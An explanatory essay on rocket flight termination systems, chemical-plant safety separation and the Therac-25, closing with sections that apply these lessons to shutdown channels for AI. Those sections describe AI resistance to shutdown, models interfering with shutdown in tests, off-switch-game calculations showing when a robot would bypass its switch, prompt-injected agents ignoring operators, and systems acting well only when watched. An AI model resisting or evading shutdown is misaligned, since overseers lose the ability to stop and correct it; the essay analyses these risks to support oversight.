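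One remedy is a second source of data. Rocket Lab's own receiving equipment showed throughout that the rocket was on course. The company had a strong interest in letting the flight continue, so a range might reasonably hesitate to rely on its word during an emergency. But before launch, the range could have a different contractor set up a separate station, with separate processing, to receive the same signal.

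Nobody was hurt and the company bore most of the loss, so this kind of error is more acceptable under the range standards than a failed termination. Investigators of other accidents also have to consider the termination system as a possible cause. The inquiry into the loss of the European rocket Vega on flight VV15 examined whether the second stage's destruct system had gone off by accident and found this unlikely, according to ESA's *Vega flight VV15 findings of the Independent Inquiry Commission's investigations*.

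### An abort call that did not stop the launch

On February 9, 1993, a modified B-52 bomber was carrying a Pegasus rocket off the coast of Florida. A special rule for the mission required the crew to abort the launch if the termination system dropped out in the last six minutes. NASA's *Pegasus/SCD 1 Launch Anomaly Review Committee Final Report of March 1993* (1993) records that the receiver for destruct commands apparently dropped out for a moment. NASA's range safety officer called the abort. Several seconds later, the test conductor, who worked for the rocket's maker, Orbital Sciences, restarted the countdown. The bomber dropped the rocket, which flew normally and put two satellites into orbit.

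The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and, in *Safety Recommendation A-93-97 through -103* (1993), addressed to Orbital Sciences, criticised the lack of clear lines of authority. The test conductor and the coordinator who spoke to the aircraft were not listening to the two intercom channels most involved with range safety. Most of the staff with overall responsibility for safety were not listening to the channels used for the aircraft. The only dress rehearsal had not covered the various ways a launch might have to stop, and had finished early so that people could rest. Even so, key staff had slept an average of only 3.7 hours in the 26 hours before the launch.

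The range safety officer also had no direct radio link to the bomber, which made a second problem worse, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-93-94 through -96* (1993). The officer wanted to know whether the aircraft was at the right altitude, but the request reached the cockpit in words that a pilot would normally take to mean the altimeter setting. The copilot gave the setting first and the altitude only later. The exchange took so long that the test conductor and others confused a possible abort over altitude with the later abort over the receiver.

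Restarting the countdown was risky, even though the flight succeeded. The abort concerned equipment that would have been needed if the rocket had gone off course. The confusion could also have led the range safety officer to destroy a good rocket just after its release. A false termination like that can endanger people as well as property. The NTSB noted that nobody could guarantee that the sea and air below would be free of ships and aircraft. The bomber itself might also have been at risk.

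Unlike the destruction of a rocket, an abort before launch may be reversible, because someone else may be able to restart the countdown. In *Safety Recommendation A-93-87 through -93* (1993), the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to make every applicant for a launch licence identify who could abort the mission, hold the countdown or resume it after a hold. The power to resume matters because a safety officer's power to stop a launch achieves little if someone with less information, and more interest in going ahead, can undo the decision a few seconds later.

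### Commands that did not end the danger at once

SpaceX's Starship first flew with both of its stages on April 20, 2023. According to the company, fires from leaking propellant near the base of the booster cut a connection to the main flight computer, which lost communication with most of the engines and then control of the rocket. The onboard autonomous flight safety system issued a destruct command and all the detonators fired, but the rocket did not break up immediately. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds. The rocket broke up just under four minutes after the engines ignited.

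This is probably the clearest case for keeping the termination path separate from the flight computer, because a shutdown order sent through that computer would not have reached most of the engines. It shows just as clearly that a rocket may not stop when the command is delivered. The explosives went off as designed but did not tear the structure apart fast enough.

If a rocket's engines are still pushing and its impact point is moving at 1 km per second, the point travels 40 km during a 40-second delay. It travels only 250 metres in the quarter of a second that most ranges allow, so limit lines drawn for the shorter delay would be in the wrong place. Starship was over the Gulf of Mexico, so the delay did not bring the wreckage down on a town. The original design would have passed a test that ended when the detonators fired. SpaceX strengthened the system and tested it again before the next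 flight.

On Starship's seventh flight, on January 16, 2025, the upper stage was much higher and faster when it failed. SpaceX reported that a propellant leak had fed fires near the engines, all but one of the engines had shut down, and contact had ended a little over eight minutes into the flight. At that point the safety system was working and the stage had not yet broken any of the rules that would trigger its destruction. The stage broke up about three minutes later, and SpaceX later concluded that the safety system had triggered automatically and that the break-up had gone as expected. Debris fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands. Air traffic controllers had to divert or hold aircraft, and there was a report of minor damage to a car.

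The stage was travelling at about 6 km per second when contact ended, and termination at that speed can't make the pieces land in one place. Heavy, compact pieces keep their speed for longer than light, flat ones, so even fragments that separate at the same moment can land far apart. The system may have worked as designed, but people on the islands still found pieces of rocket. Protecting people depends mostly on the choice of route and on clearing aircraft out of the way. The next Starship broke up over the same region less than two months later, again disrupting air traffic.

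On March 30, 2025, the German company Isar Aerospace lost control of its first Spectrum rocket shortly after it left Andøya in Norway. The flight was terminated after about 30 seconds, and the rocket, still full of propellant, fell into the sea near the pad and exploded on impact. This can be an acceptable safe state over empty sea, but the same fall onto a harbour would have been a disaster.

### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

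The table can't be used to calculate a rate, such as one false termination in seven, because it includes only flights where something instructive happened. Suppose that 50 launches in 1,000 need terminating, and that the equipment works in 49 of them. The true failure rate is one in 50. If the failure leads to a long public report, and people write about only two of the successes, a reader of the published accounts will find one failure in three.

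The denominator also depends on the question. To calculate how often termination fails when needed, we divide by all flights that needed it, including any in which nobody gave an order and the rocket happened to land harmlessly. For the rate of false terminations, we divide by the number of flights that should have continued. We can't calculate either rate from the National Research Council's count of 22 destruct orders in 604 launches, because it doesn't show how often officers were right to send an order or to refrain.

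Some flights are hard to classify even after a full investigation. Ariane 501's destruct system fired correctly, but the rocket was already breaking up, so one analyst could count it as a success and another could leave the flight out. VA241 might be a missed termination or a correct decision to wait. In a sample of seven, reclassifying one flight changes the rate by 14 percentage points.

A better estimate would start from a complete list of launches. A NASA study of American launch vehicles from 1980 to 2015 includes a baseline survey of failures, which is the right kind of starting point. Someone would then have to establish for each failure whether the flight needed terminating, when the order went out, and how long the rocket took to stop being dangerous. They would also have to search the successful launches for close calls like Pegasus, which appears in a list of results only as having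 reached orbit.

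## What changed when the decision to terminate moved onto the rocket?

On Starship's first flight in April 2023, a unit on the rocket issued the destruct command, not an officer on the ground. An officer needs data sent from the rocket to make a decision and a radio link to carry it out. An autonomous flight safety system needs neither, because it measures the rocket's position with its own sensors, compares the result with rules that people loaded before launch, and sends the firing signal through wires on the rocket. The arming devices, explosives and engine valves that receive the signal are much the same as before.

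The unit described in NASA's *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)* weighs less than 3 pounds (about 1.4 kg) and normally uses less than 7 watts.

### From a position reading to a firing signal

*An Autonomous Flight Safety System*, by Bull and Lanzi, describes a design that NASA began flying in 2006. It uses GPS receivers and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. GPS gives an accurate position, but interference, jamming or the rocket's own exhaust can block the signal. The inertial sensors cover short gaps because they need no outside signal, and the GPS data correct the errors that the inertial sensors build up over time.

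Every processor in the unit receives data from every sensor. Each processor rejects messages that are damaged, too old or physically implausible, then compares the remaining sensors and discards any that disagree with the main group. It uses the rest to calculate the impact point and identify the phase of flight, such as whether a stage is still thrusting, and then tests the rules.

If a violation lasts long enough, a processor switches on an "arm" signal and then a "fire" signal. Two voting circuits each combine the signals from all the processors, and each has its own path to the explosives. The power comes from batteries separate from the rocket's. Before launch, the unit can stop the countdown if one of its parts develops a fault.

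SpaceX's Falcon 9 carries two such boxes, each with duplicate sensor inputs, and either can terminate the flight, according to *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy* (Prokop, Dorney and colleagues, 2021).

Safety staff and the launch operator agree on the rules before the flight, as they do when an officer decides whether to terminate, and store them in a file that people can read. Bull and Lanzi's design has four types of rule.

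| Rule | What the unit checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Whether a value has passed a limit | A stage has failed to ignite |
| Map boundary | Whether the rocket or its impact point is inside an area | The impact point has left the permitted area |
| Gate | Whether the rocket or its impact point has passed a line | Passing the line activates another rule |
| Green time | How long the unit has had no valid position data | The impact point could have reached a limit line by now |

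### A boundary rule in numbers

In the earlier example, an impact point was heading for a town at 5 km per second and the officer needed three seconds to react. Suppose an autonomous unit replaces the officer and checks the impact point ten times a second. Its timer starts at zero, gains 0.1 seconds for each reading beyond the limit line, and loses 0.1 seconds for each reading on the safe side, but never drops below zero. The unit arms the system when the timer reaches 0.2 seconds and fires it at 0.5.

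The fifth reading in a row beyond the line triggers the firing signal, at most half a second after the impact point crossed. The point moves up to 2.5 km in that time. If we add the same 1.25 km for the termination itself and the same 10 km for scattered debris, the line has to be 13.75 km short of the town. With the officer, it had to be 26.25 km short. (A real calculation would also include delays in the sensors and processors.)

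A single bad reading doesn't make the unit fire, because the timer rises to 0.1 seconds and drops back to zero. But a rocket may fly along the edge of the permitted area, so that two of every three readings are beyond the line. If each safe reading reset the timer to zero, the timer would never pass 0.2 seconds and the unit would never fire. Because the timer counts down gradually, it reaches 0.5 seconds at the eleventh reading. Bull and Lanzi ruled out an instant reset for this reason.

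NASA, the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA developed the Core Autonomous Safety Software (CASS), which has the same kind of timer. The Falcon 9's unit uses CASS with a "wrapper", SpaceX's software for connecting it to the rocket's hardware.

Rule writers also have to decide what happens when sensors disagree. Cherry and Russett, in *Core Autonomous Safety Software (CASS) Operational Release (OR) Comparison*, explain that since the second release, a vote has needed a quorum of at least three valid results. If only two sensors still give valid results, the rule writer can require both to show a violation or let one be enough. A faulty receiver can cause the loss of a good rocket if one is enough, or keep a dangerous rocket flying if both are needed. The rule writer also has to choose what happens when no sensor gives a valid result. An officer could weigh these things during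 the flight, but the unit can only apply a choice made beforehand.

### Which computer makes the decision?

Some official accounts are misleading about which computer makes the decision. In *New flight termination system improves launch tempo*, an article from a Space Force public affairs office, Raub quotes a range engineer who says that computing and analysis move to the "onboard flight computer". Read literally, this means the computer steering the rocket also decides whether to destroy it, much as on Sea Launch's rocket.

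The technical documents describe a separate unit. Bull and Lanzi required "complete functional independence from the launch vehicle", and Prokop and colleagues list the same feature for the Falcon 9's system. "Flight computer" normally means the computer that steers the rocket, but the engineer probably meant one that flies on it, which would be correct.

The termination unit is not fully separate from the rocket's other systems, though. NASA's equipment list for an autonomous system includes a flight computer and the vehicle's battery among the tracking equipment, which is listed apart from the termination unit. The latest release of CASS can also take in data from the host rocket, which helps the unit detect events such as engine ignition sooner and more accurately. Relying on this data creates a new way to fail. If a rule applies only after the second stage ignites, and the rocket's flight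 computer wrongly reports that it has not ignited, the rule never becomes active. A cautious rule writer would also let the unit's own sensors activate the rule.

An autonomous unit needs position data to work, so the Range Commanders Council extends its survivability requirements to the tracking equipment. Radar can still follow a ground-commanded rocket after its onboard sensors fail, but an autonomous unit may have no such backup.

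### Test flights and the 2025 deadline

NASA flew its first prototype, unconnected to any explosives, on a small research rocket from White Sands, New Mexico, on April 5, 2006. Engineers gave one processor rules that a normal flight would satisfy, and gave a second processor three extra rules that a normal flight would break. One extra rule protected an imaginary island, and another required a third stage to ignite, although the rocket had only two stages. The second processor issued a destruct command for each of the three violations, as intended.

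The next test was more informative because the rocket carrying the prototype, SpaceX's Falcon 1, failed to reach orbit on March 21, 2007. Both processors issued the arm and fire signals because of a "moving gate", a line that changes position during the flight. The team had included it to imitate an officer's judgement that a rocket is flying erratically.

The Falcon 9 then carried its unit on thirteen flights in shadow mode, in which the unit ran its rules but could not terminate the flight. Shadow flights on healthy rockets mainly test for false alarms. Even if none occurred in thirteen flights, the confidence calculation used earlier would show only that the false-alarm rate was below about 21%. Most of the evidence for the software therefore has to come from simulations.

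The unit became the Falcon 9's primary termination system on February 19, 2017, and SpaceX used it on every Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy launch from then through at least early 2021. Rocket Lab, which lost a healthy Electron to a termination command from the ground in 2017, had flown an autonomous system in shadow mode four times by mid-2019 and planned one more shadow flight before relying on it.

The Space Force then required conversion to autonomous systems. Space Launch Delta 30, which runs the Western Range in California, lists an instruction requiring space launch users of that range and the Eastern Range in Florida to convert by October 1, 2025. SpaceX and Blue Origin had already converted when Air & Space Forces Magazine previewed the 2022 launches in *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*. United Launch Alliance, which then flew the Atlas and Delta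 rockets, had not, but the Space Force expected the company's new Vulcan rocket to have an autonomous system.

By December 2025, Marzolf (2025) was describing autonomous termination systems as standard equipment in space launches. As of December 2026, the conversion deadline is more than a year past, but that doesn't show how many rockets have converted, and some older ones may still use the radio system. The Range Commanders Council's 2025 standard still covers radio receivers in detail, presumably partly because the council's members also test missiles and drones.

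### Why the ranges wanted it

The clearest safety benefit is speed. NASA estimates that removing the officer saves three to five seconds. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, ground staff have three to five seconds to abort a flight, and only about 2.5 of those are available for interpreting the data and deciding. At 5 km per second, the time saved lets the rocket fly another 15 to 25 km before it has to be destroyed.

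Coverage was another reason to move the decision onto the rocket. A ground transmitter needs a clear line of sight to the rocket, so a flight beyond the horizon needs more stations downrange. Bull and Lanzi reported that the ships and aircraft filling the gaps were being retired because they cost too much. They also reported that powerful military radars, which shared a frequency band with the termination transmitters, had sometimes made it impossible to send a termination command to a vehicle in flight.

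The other reasons are mostly about money and scheduling. At the time of Bull and Lanzi's paper, range services averaged about $500,000 for each Atlas or Delta launch attempt, and tests of the termination and tracking equipment cost another $200,000. SpaceX later estimated that its autonomous system halved its range-related expenses. General Stephen Purdy, who commanded the Florida range, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a launch needed about 16 range systems with ground-commanded termination and about five with an autonomous unit. The Space Force expected to free up 13 staff once every company had converted to autonomous systems. Ground equipment on the Florida coast is also hard to maintain, because salt corrodes it and animals chew through the wires.

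The range needed several days to reconfigure its equipment between different types of rocket, according to Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*. In 2017 it aimed to handle 48 launches a year by 2020, about three times its recent average. SpaceX also wanted to land two Falcon Heavy boosters in Florida at once, which could have overwhelmed officers following each one from the ground. The number of boosters matters much less if each carries its own unit to decide whether to terminate.

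Ranges would probably have wanted this change even if autonomous systems were no safer than officers. The safety claims may still be right, but this is a reason to examine carefully what the ranges gave up.

### What the ranges gave up and what they kept

Range staff still write the rules. In an Air Force statement quoted by Spaceflight Now, the chief engineer of the unit that runs the Florida range said the change moved work to before launch. Space Launch Delta 30 also sets requirements for a launch-day display, so people still watch the flight, but the data they receive are no longer critical to safety. A ground-equipment fault like the one on Electron's first flight would leave them with a blank display but not end the flight.

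Moving the decision onto the rocket mainly sacrificed human judgement during the flight. Major Bieringer destroyed the Challenger boosters after seeing one of them on television, when the impact-point display was useless. An autonomous unit can test only the conditions written into its rules. A modern unit on each booster might have handled the Challenger accident well, since it would have tracked the booster directly and could have applied an ordinary boundary rule. It's harder to say what would happen in a failure that no rule covers.

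A human officer can also destroy a rocket unnecessarily. In remarks reported by Spaceflight Now, Bob Cabana, a former astronaut who was then director of NASA's Kennedy Space Center, argued that an officer might terminate a rocket near the edge of its corridor just as its guidance was bringing it back. He thought a well-made automatic system could detect the correction in time and would be safer and more reliable than a person. He also joked that shuttle astronauts used to visit the officers before launch and show them pictures of their children. An officer's reluctance to kill a crew may prevent an unnecessary termination, but it may also delay a necessary one until it is too late to protect people on the ground.

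Without a command link, nobody on the ground can order a termination that the unit has missed or stop one that it is about to carry out by mistake. An autonomous system can keep the link. Bull and Lanzi designed theirs so that it could exchange control with a ground officer during the flight or act as the officer's backup. But keeping the link for the whole flight would mean keeping many of the transmitters and staff that the ranges wanted to remove.

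Crewed flights make the loss of the link more serious. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) tells developers to assess whether people need to be able to monitor, command or override the termination unit, and to allow for a delay so the crew can escape. On an uncrewed rocket, designers generally prefer a wrong termination to a missed one, and many unrecoverable errors in the unit will destroy the vehicle, but no single fault is allowed to do so when a crew is on board.

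The Range Commanders Council's power safeguard is an example of this preference. If an autonomous unit can survive a power interruption of only one millisecond, the safeguard has to trigger termination after half a millisecond, while the unit is still working.

Launch ranges let the rocket trigger its own termination but kept the termination system separate from guidance. The autonomous unit has the same reliability target as a ground-commanded system, 0.999 at 95% confidence, and still needs its own power and duplicate paths to the explosives. Running the termination rules on the flight computer would presumably have saved even more weight and money, since that computer already has power and position data. Bull and Lanzi thought the simple onboard checks on Sea Launch's rocket and some others gave enough protection only over very remote ocean.

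### The same software on both processors

The processors in an autonomous unit can share a software mistake, as the guidance units on Ariane 501 did. Prokop (2022) notes in *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* that this normally happens when redundant computers run the same program. This makes it hard to show that an autonomous system meets the Range Commanders Council's ban on single software failures that disable both termination paths.

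Separating the termination unit from the guidance system still helps, because a mistake in the guidance software is unlikely to also appear in termination software that different people wrote for a different purpose.

But a mistake in CASS could affect rockets from several companies, because each company supplies its own wrapper and rules but uses the same core program. NASA's 2024 guidance describes a CASS-based system as the only autonomous one the Space Force had approved, and says several rockets used it or planned to.

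Cherry and Russett list two known errors in the first release of CASS, which the government certified in July 2015. If the impact point lay one degree beyond the 180-degree meridian in the Pacific, the software could give its longitude as 181 degrees instead of −179. Both numbers describe the same place, but a rule that compared the longitude with a limit could produce the wrong answer. The other error could give invalid results when a rule used the same table of values more than once.

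Engineers also found vulnerabilities in the moving-gate calculation and removed that feature from the second release. The idea was still useful, since NASA's prototype had used a moving gate to detect the failing Falcon 1. Cherry and Russett don't report that any of these problems caused a wrong termination, but the problems reached users despite certification.

A company that stays with the first release can ask for corrected code, but must then recertify the software itself. It may prefer to work around the error, for example by making a second copy of the table. The government certified updated versions of the second and third releases in May and June 2026, and Cherry and Russett recommend the third. The third release has 28,632 lines of code, compared with 13,460 in the first. Its extra features make rules simpler to write, but there is more code to check.

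A correct program can still apply a wrong rule. If someone draws a limit line in the wrong place and loads the same file into both processors, both will produce the same wrong result, just as the guidance units on Ariane flight VA241 had the same wrong heading. CASS checks the file with a checksum, a number calculated from its contents that changes if the contents do. The third release lengthened the checksum from 16 bits to 32, which cuts the chance of missing random damage from about one in 65,000 to one in four billion. But a checksum can't detect a misplaced line, because the file is exactly as its author wrote it.

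Finding that kind of mistake requires testing the rules against simulated flights. Space Launch Delta 30 sets out a validation campaign with test cases for each set of mission data. Bull and Lanzi describe a facility at Wallops Island, Virginia, that simulates satellite and inertial signals to test rules on normal and failing flights. These tests work best if someone other than the rule writer chooses the flights and the correct responses, because the writer may repeat the same mistake in the test.

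Independent reviewers also check the software, which can take years. When NASA submitted its own autonomous unit's software for review, reviewers "found some errors", the director of NASA's Wallops facility said in a talk (SpaceNews, 2020). The reviewers came from a NASA centre for independent software checks, the FAA, and the bases that host the Florida and California ranges. Software problems delayed the system's certification for Electron launches from Wallops by more than two years, according to SpaceNews. Electron first launched from Wallops on January 24, 2023, and NASA's software became fully certified on March 3.

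A range could go further and require two programs written by different teams. This would reduce the risk of a shared mistake, but the range would have to certify both programs. If either program could fire the explosives alone, a false alarm from either could destroy the rocket. If both had to agree, a mistake in either could block a necessary termination.

Sharing one program at least lets many companies benefit from a single careful review. Eighteen companies had asked for the software when NASA announced that its unit was ready, and each could start from code that the reviewers had already corrected.

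## Why not let an AI system's own software carry out the order to stop?

Launch ranges began allowing the decision to terminate a flight to be made on board the rocket, but not by the flight computer. There are two reasons for similar caution with AI. The system's software may fail, as a flight computer can, and be unable to carry out an order to stop. Unlike a flight computer, an AI system pursuing a goal may also have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Ordinary failure is already a good reason for a separate channel, even if the idea of an AI resisting shutdown seems far-fetched.

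### Software that cannot carry out the order

An AI system's software can fail to carry out an order to stop even if the model has no goal of its own. Suppose an operator tells an AI agent to stop while it is deleting old files from a company's servers. If the program around the model has crashed, nothing reads the order, but deletions the agent has already started may continue. If an administrator has misconfigured the system, the order may reach a test copy of the agent, which stops and reports success while the real one keeps deleting files. If an attacker has taken over the agent, perhaps by hiding instructions in a web page it read, the attacker can tell it to ignore the operator.

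Chemical plants have a similar problem. A computer called the basic process control system runs the plant from minute to minute by adjusting valves and pumps. A second system, the safety instrumented system, monitors for dangerous readings and shuts equipment down. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standard for these safety systems, IEC 61511. The first edition (IEC, 2003) required designers to keep the control system separate enough that it could not compromise the safety system, unless they built the control system to the safety standard too.

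The standard also limits how far engineers may rely on an ordinary control system to prevent accidents. They must assume that it would fail more than one time in ten when needed, whereas a rocket's termination system is allowed to fail only one time in 1,000. The IEC reminds engineers that part of the control system may itself have started the emergency.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), an industry group's guide, gives several reasons to separate control and safety systems besides preventing shared failures. Engineers change a control system far more often than a safety system, and separation lets them do so without disturbing the safety system. It also makes the safety system easier to test and to protect from hackers. Protecting the safety system from changes probably matters even more for AI, because developers often update models and the programs around them.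 If those programs also carry out the order to stop, any update could prevent the order from working.

The guide describes four degrees of separation.

| Arrangement | What the control and safety systems share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No networks, controllers or engineering workstations |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineering workstation |
| Common | The same controller |

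The older approach in industrial plants is to air-gap the safety system from the control system. Integrating the two is increasingly popular, but few plants run both on a common controller. The 61508 Association warns that security risks grow with integration. If both systems share a workstation, someone who gets past its access controls may be able to alter both, even if their controllers are separate. An AI company could make the same mistake by letting one administrator account control both an agent and the equipment for shutting it down. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also tells plants to look for shared power supplies, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and staff.

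The requirement for separation has exceptions, as does the range standard for rockets. Ed Marszal, who has served on the American committee for these standards since 1994, discusses the second edition in a podcast from Kenexis, the consultancy he runs. He says the two systems may share a device such as a sensor, as long as a failure of the control system cannot compromise the safety function.

The standard also calls for a manual stop, such as a push button, that does not depend on the safety system's own computer. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal traces this rule to a second-hand story about a DuPont plant. In that story, water from a malfunctioning toilet flooded a controller, the controller switched on every output, and engineers had to rip out wires by hand.

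A switch between the safety computer and each valve would meet the rule, but the wiring is very expensive when the control room is a mile away. Most plants now use an on-screen button or a button wired into the safety computer. The standard allows this if the plant's safety specification records it. Kenexis expects the next edition to drop the independence requirement for manual stops. In February, IEC (2026) still listed the 2016 edition, with its 2017 amendment, as current.

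This weakens the precedent a little, since many plants evidently rely on a well-built safety computer to carry out a manual stop. But the safety computer is still separate from the one running the plant, so the change doesn't support sending a stop order through the controller that may have failed.

The 2003 edition let a plant use a general-purpose controller for medium-level safety functions on the strength of the controller's past record, but only if it did not use artificial intelligence or reconfigure itself while running. This rule covered the safety system rather than the plant it protected, and it predates today's models. It is still relevant to proposals for one AI to monitor and stop another, because a good record is weak evidence if the monitor may behave differently in a new situation.

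### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, relied on software for safety functions that earlier machines had left to hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal, though only eleven of the machines were ever installed.

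The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. The X-ray setting used a much stronger electron beam, which was safe only after a rotating turntable had placed equipment in its path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the strong beam could reach the patient directly.

On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25, because the computer could do the monitoring. It still had interlocks that cut power after a hardware fault, but much of the protection against a wrong setting now came from the same software that chose the setting. One programmer had written that software over several years, starting from code for a still older machine.

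AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion without justifying the number, which apparently covered only failures of the computer's hardware.

| Overdose | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | AECL told the clinic's physicist that the fault he suspected was not possible |
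| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | AECL blamed a small switch and modified it |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | AECL replied that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | AECL suggested an electrical problem at the hospital, which found none and put the machine back into use |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | Investigators found a software fault |
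| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell customers to stop routine treatment |

The fault at Tyler was a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which parts of a program finish. The operator had selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction completed in that time. The turntable then moved to the position for electrons while the beam stayed at the strength for X-rays.

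The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. The software used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position, and zero meant no check was necessary. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the machine skipped the check. Ariane 501 was also lost because a number was too large for the space programmers had allowed for it.

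The causes of the earlier overdoses are less certain, partly because nobody investigated the one at Marietta carefully at the time. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a teaching case, notes that investigators at first assumed a hardware fault and did not look at the software.

Hardware interlocks would probably have prevented at least some of the Therac-25 injuries. After the accidents, investigators found related software faults in the Therac-20. These faults had hurt nobody because that machine had kept its hardware interlocks. The comparison is unusually direct evidence that separate protection can prevent injuries, although the two machines also differed in other ways. Canadian regulators had asked AECL for more hardware interlocks in November 1985, before four of the six overdoses.

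AECL's eventual repairs included a circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and stopped the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent safety mechanism against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. The circuit could stop the beam even if nobody had identified the faulty line of code. An independent shutdown channel for AI would likewise let an operator stop a system before anyone understood why it was misbehaving.

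Separate shutdown hardware can still fail along with the controller if both rely on the same mistaken assumption about what counts as dangerous. Leveson and Turner found that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in what engineers asked the software to do, and that coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are less typical. Looking back after thirty years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson warned that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, so even a physical switch can depend on the program that operates it.

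### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the argument about incentives as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* quotes the longer version from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. If a machine with the goal of fetching coffee is intelligent enough, it will work out that it can't fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off. Disabling the switch therefore helps it achieve its goal. The same reasoning applies to curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi.

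Russell's argument that an AI may resist shutdown does not assume, as some critics do, that someone must first program it to preserve itself. A machine indifferent to its own existence may still protect itself because it has to keep running to achieve its goal, just as a traveller with no interest in cars keeps the tank full.

The argument also assumes that the system pursues a goal that shutdown would interrupt, understands that shutdown is possible, and chooses its actions by their consequences. An agent that works on a project for days fits this description better than a chatbot answering one question, which barely fits it. If the system's goal is "fetch the coffee unless someone tells you to stop", stopping on request is not a failure. But it is hard to give a system that goal reliably, because developers shape a model's behaviour through training and can't simply write a goal into it.

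Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the concern is more than theoretical. The tests do not show how often models would do this in ordinary use, or that the models value their own survival. Training that rewards finishing a task could also lead a model to interfere with shutdown.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

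Suppose the robot thinks that an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If the human always judges correctly, waiting is better. The human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision prevents the loss of 20. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Waiting is then worth

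0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This falls to 4 when e is one third. If the human errs more often than that, the robot expects to serve the human better by bypassing the switch.

The robot's confidence also matters. Suppose it puts the chance that the action is good at 95%. Acting at once is now worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the advantage of waiting disappears when the human errs about 9.5% of the time. HSE assumes that a plant operator typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. If the human erred that often, the 80% robot would wait and the 95% robot would narrowly prefer to act. A completely certain robot would act without waiting for a human who made any mistakes at all.

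A robot may sometimes be right to ignore an order to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain of its own judgment would treat a competent adult the same way. It compares its own estimate of the best action with its estimate of how well the human can judge, and either could be wrong.

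For the robot to have a reason to wait, it must also believe that the human's decision depends on whether the action is good. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 4, and the robot would do better to protect itself. The same is true if an operator seems to shut systems down at random.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the paper's main model of human error allows for this. In that model, the probability that the human permits an action worth U is 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. With β at 10, the human in the example would wrongly block the good action about 27% of the time but permit the bad one only about 12% of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 5.4, which is still more than acting would be worth.

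Developers could try to make the robot less certain, but a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the analysis to any pattern of belief and human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

The game leaves out some ways the robot could get round the human. If another source of information about what the human wants is available, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. More importantly, the game assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human. If training has given it some other goal, the human's decision gives it no information about how to achieve that goal, so it has no reason to wait. The result is encouraging about how a well-designed system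 would behave, but an operator can't use it to determine whether a particular system is well designed.

### Training or separation?

A developer might conclude that training a model to accept shutdown matters more than building a switch. A capable system with a reason to avoid shutdown may find a weakness in the switch that its designers missed. It could also behave well whenever people are watching, so nobody thinks to use the switch. A model trained to accept shutdown would do neither. The training also stays with the weights if they are moved or copied out of the building that has the switch.

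Similarly, according to IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the best way to make a plant safe is usually to design an inherently safe process, and protective systems can then deal with the remaining risk. For example, using a less dangerous chemical is better than adding another alarm. By the same reasoning, developers should first try to build a model that has no reason to resist shutdown.

Training an AI system to obey a stop order can't make its software obey after a crash, and the training may not hold up against an attacker who has taken control. It is also hard to check whether the training worked because, as Conitzer points out, a system may appear to pursue the right objective during evaluation and then fail to do so in other situations. Every copy of the model would have the same defect.

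A separate shutdown channel lets an operator stop the system, but the operator still has to notice the problem and be willing to act. Conitzer notes that people may struggle to judge whether an AI should be shut down, and that they may put it off because they want to keep the benefits. A system that can mislead the operator may also be able to avoid shutdown without interfering with the channel.

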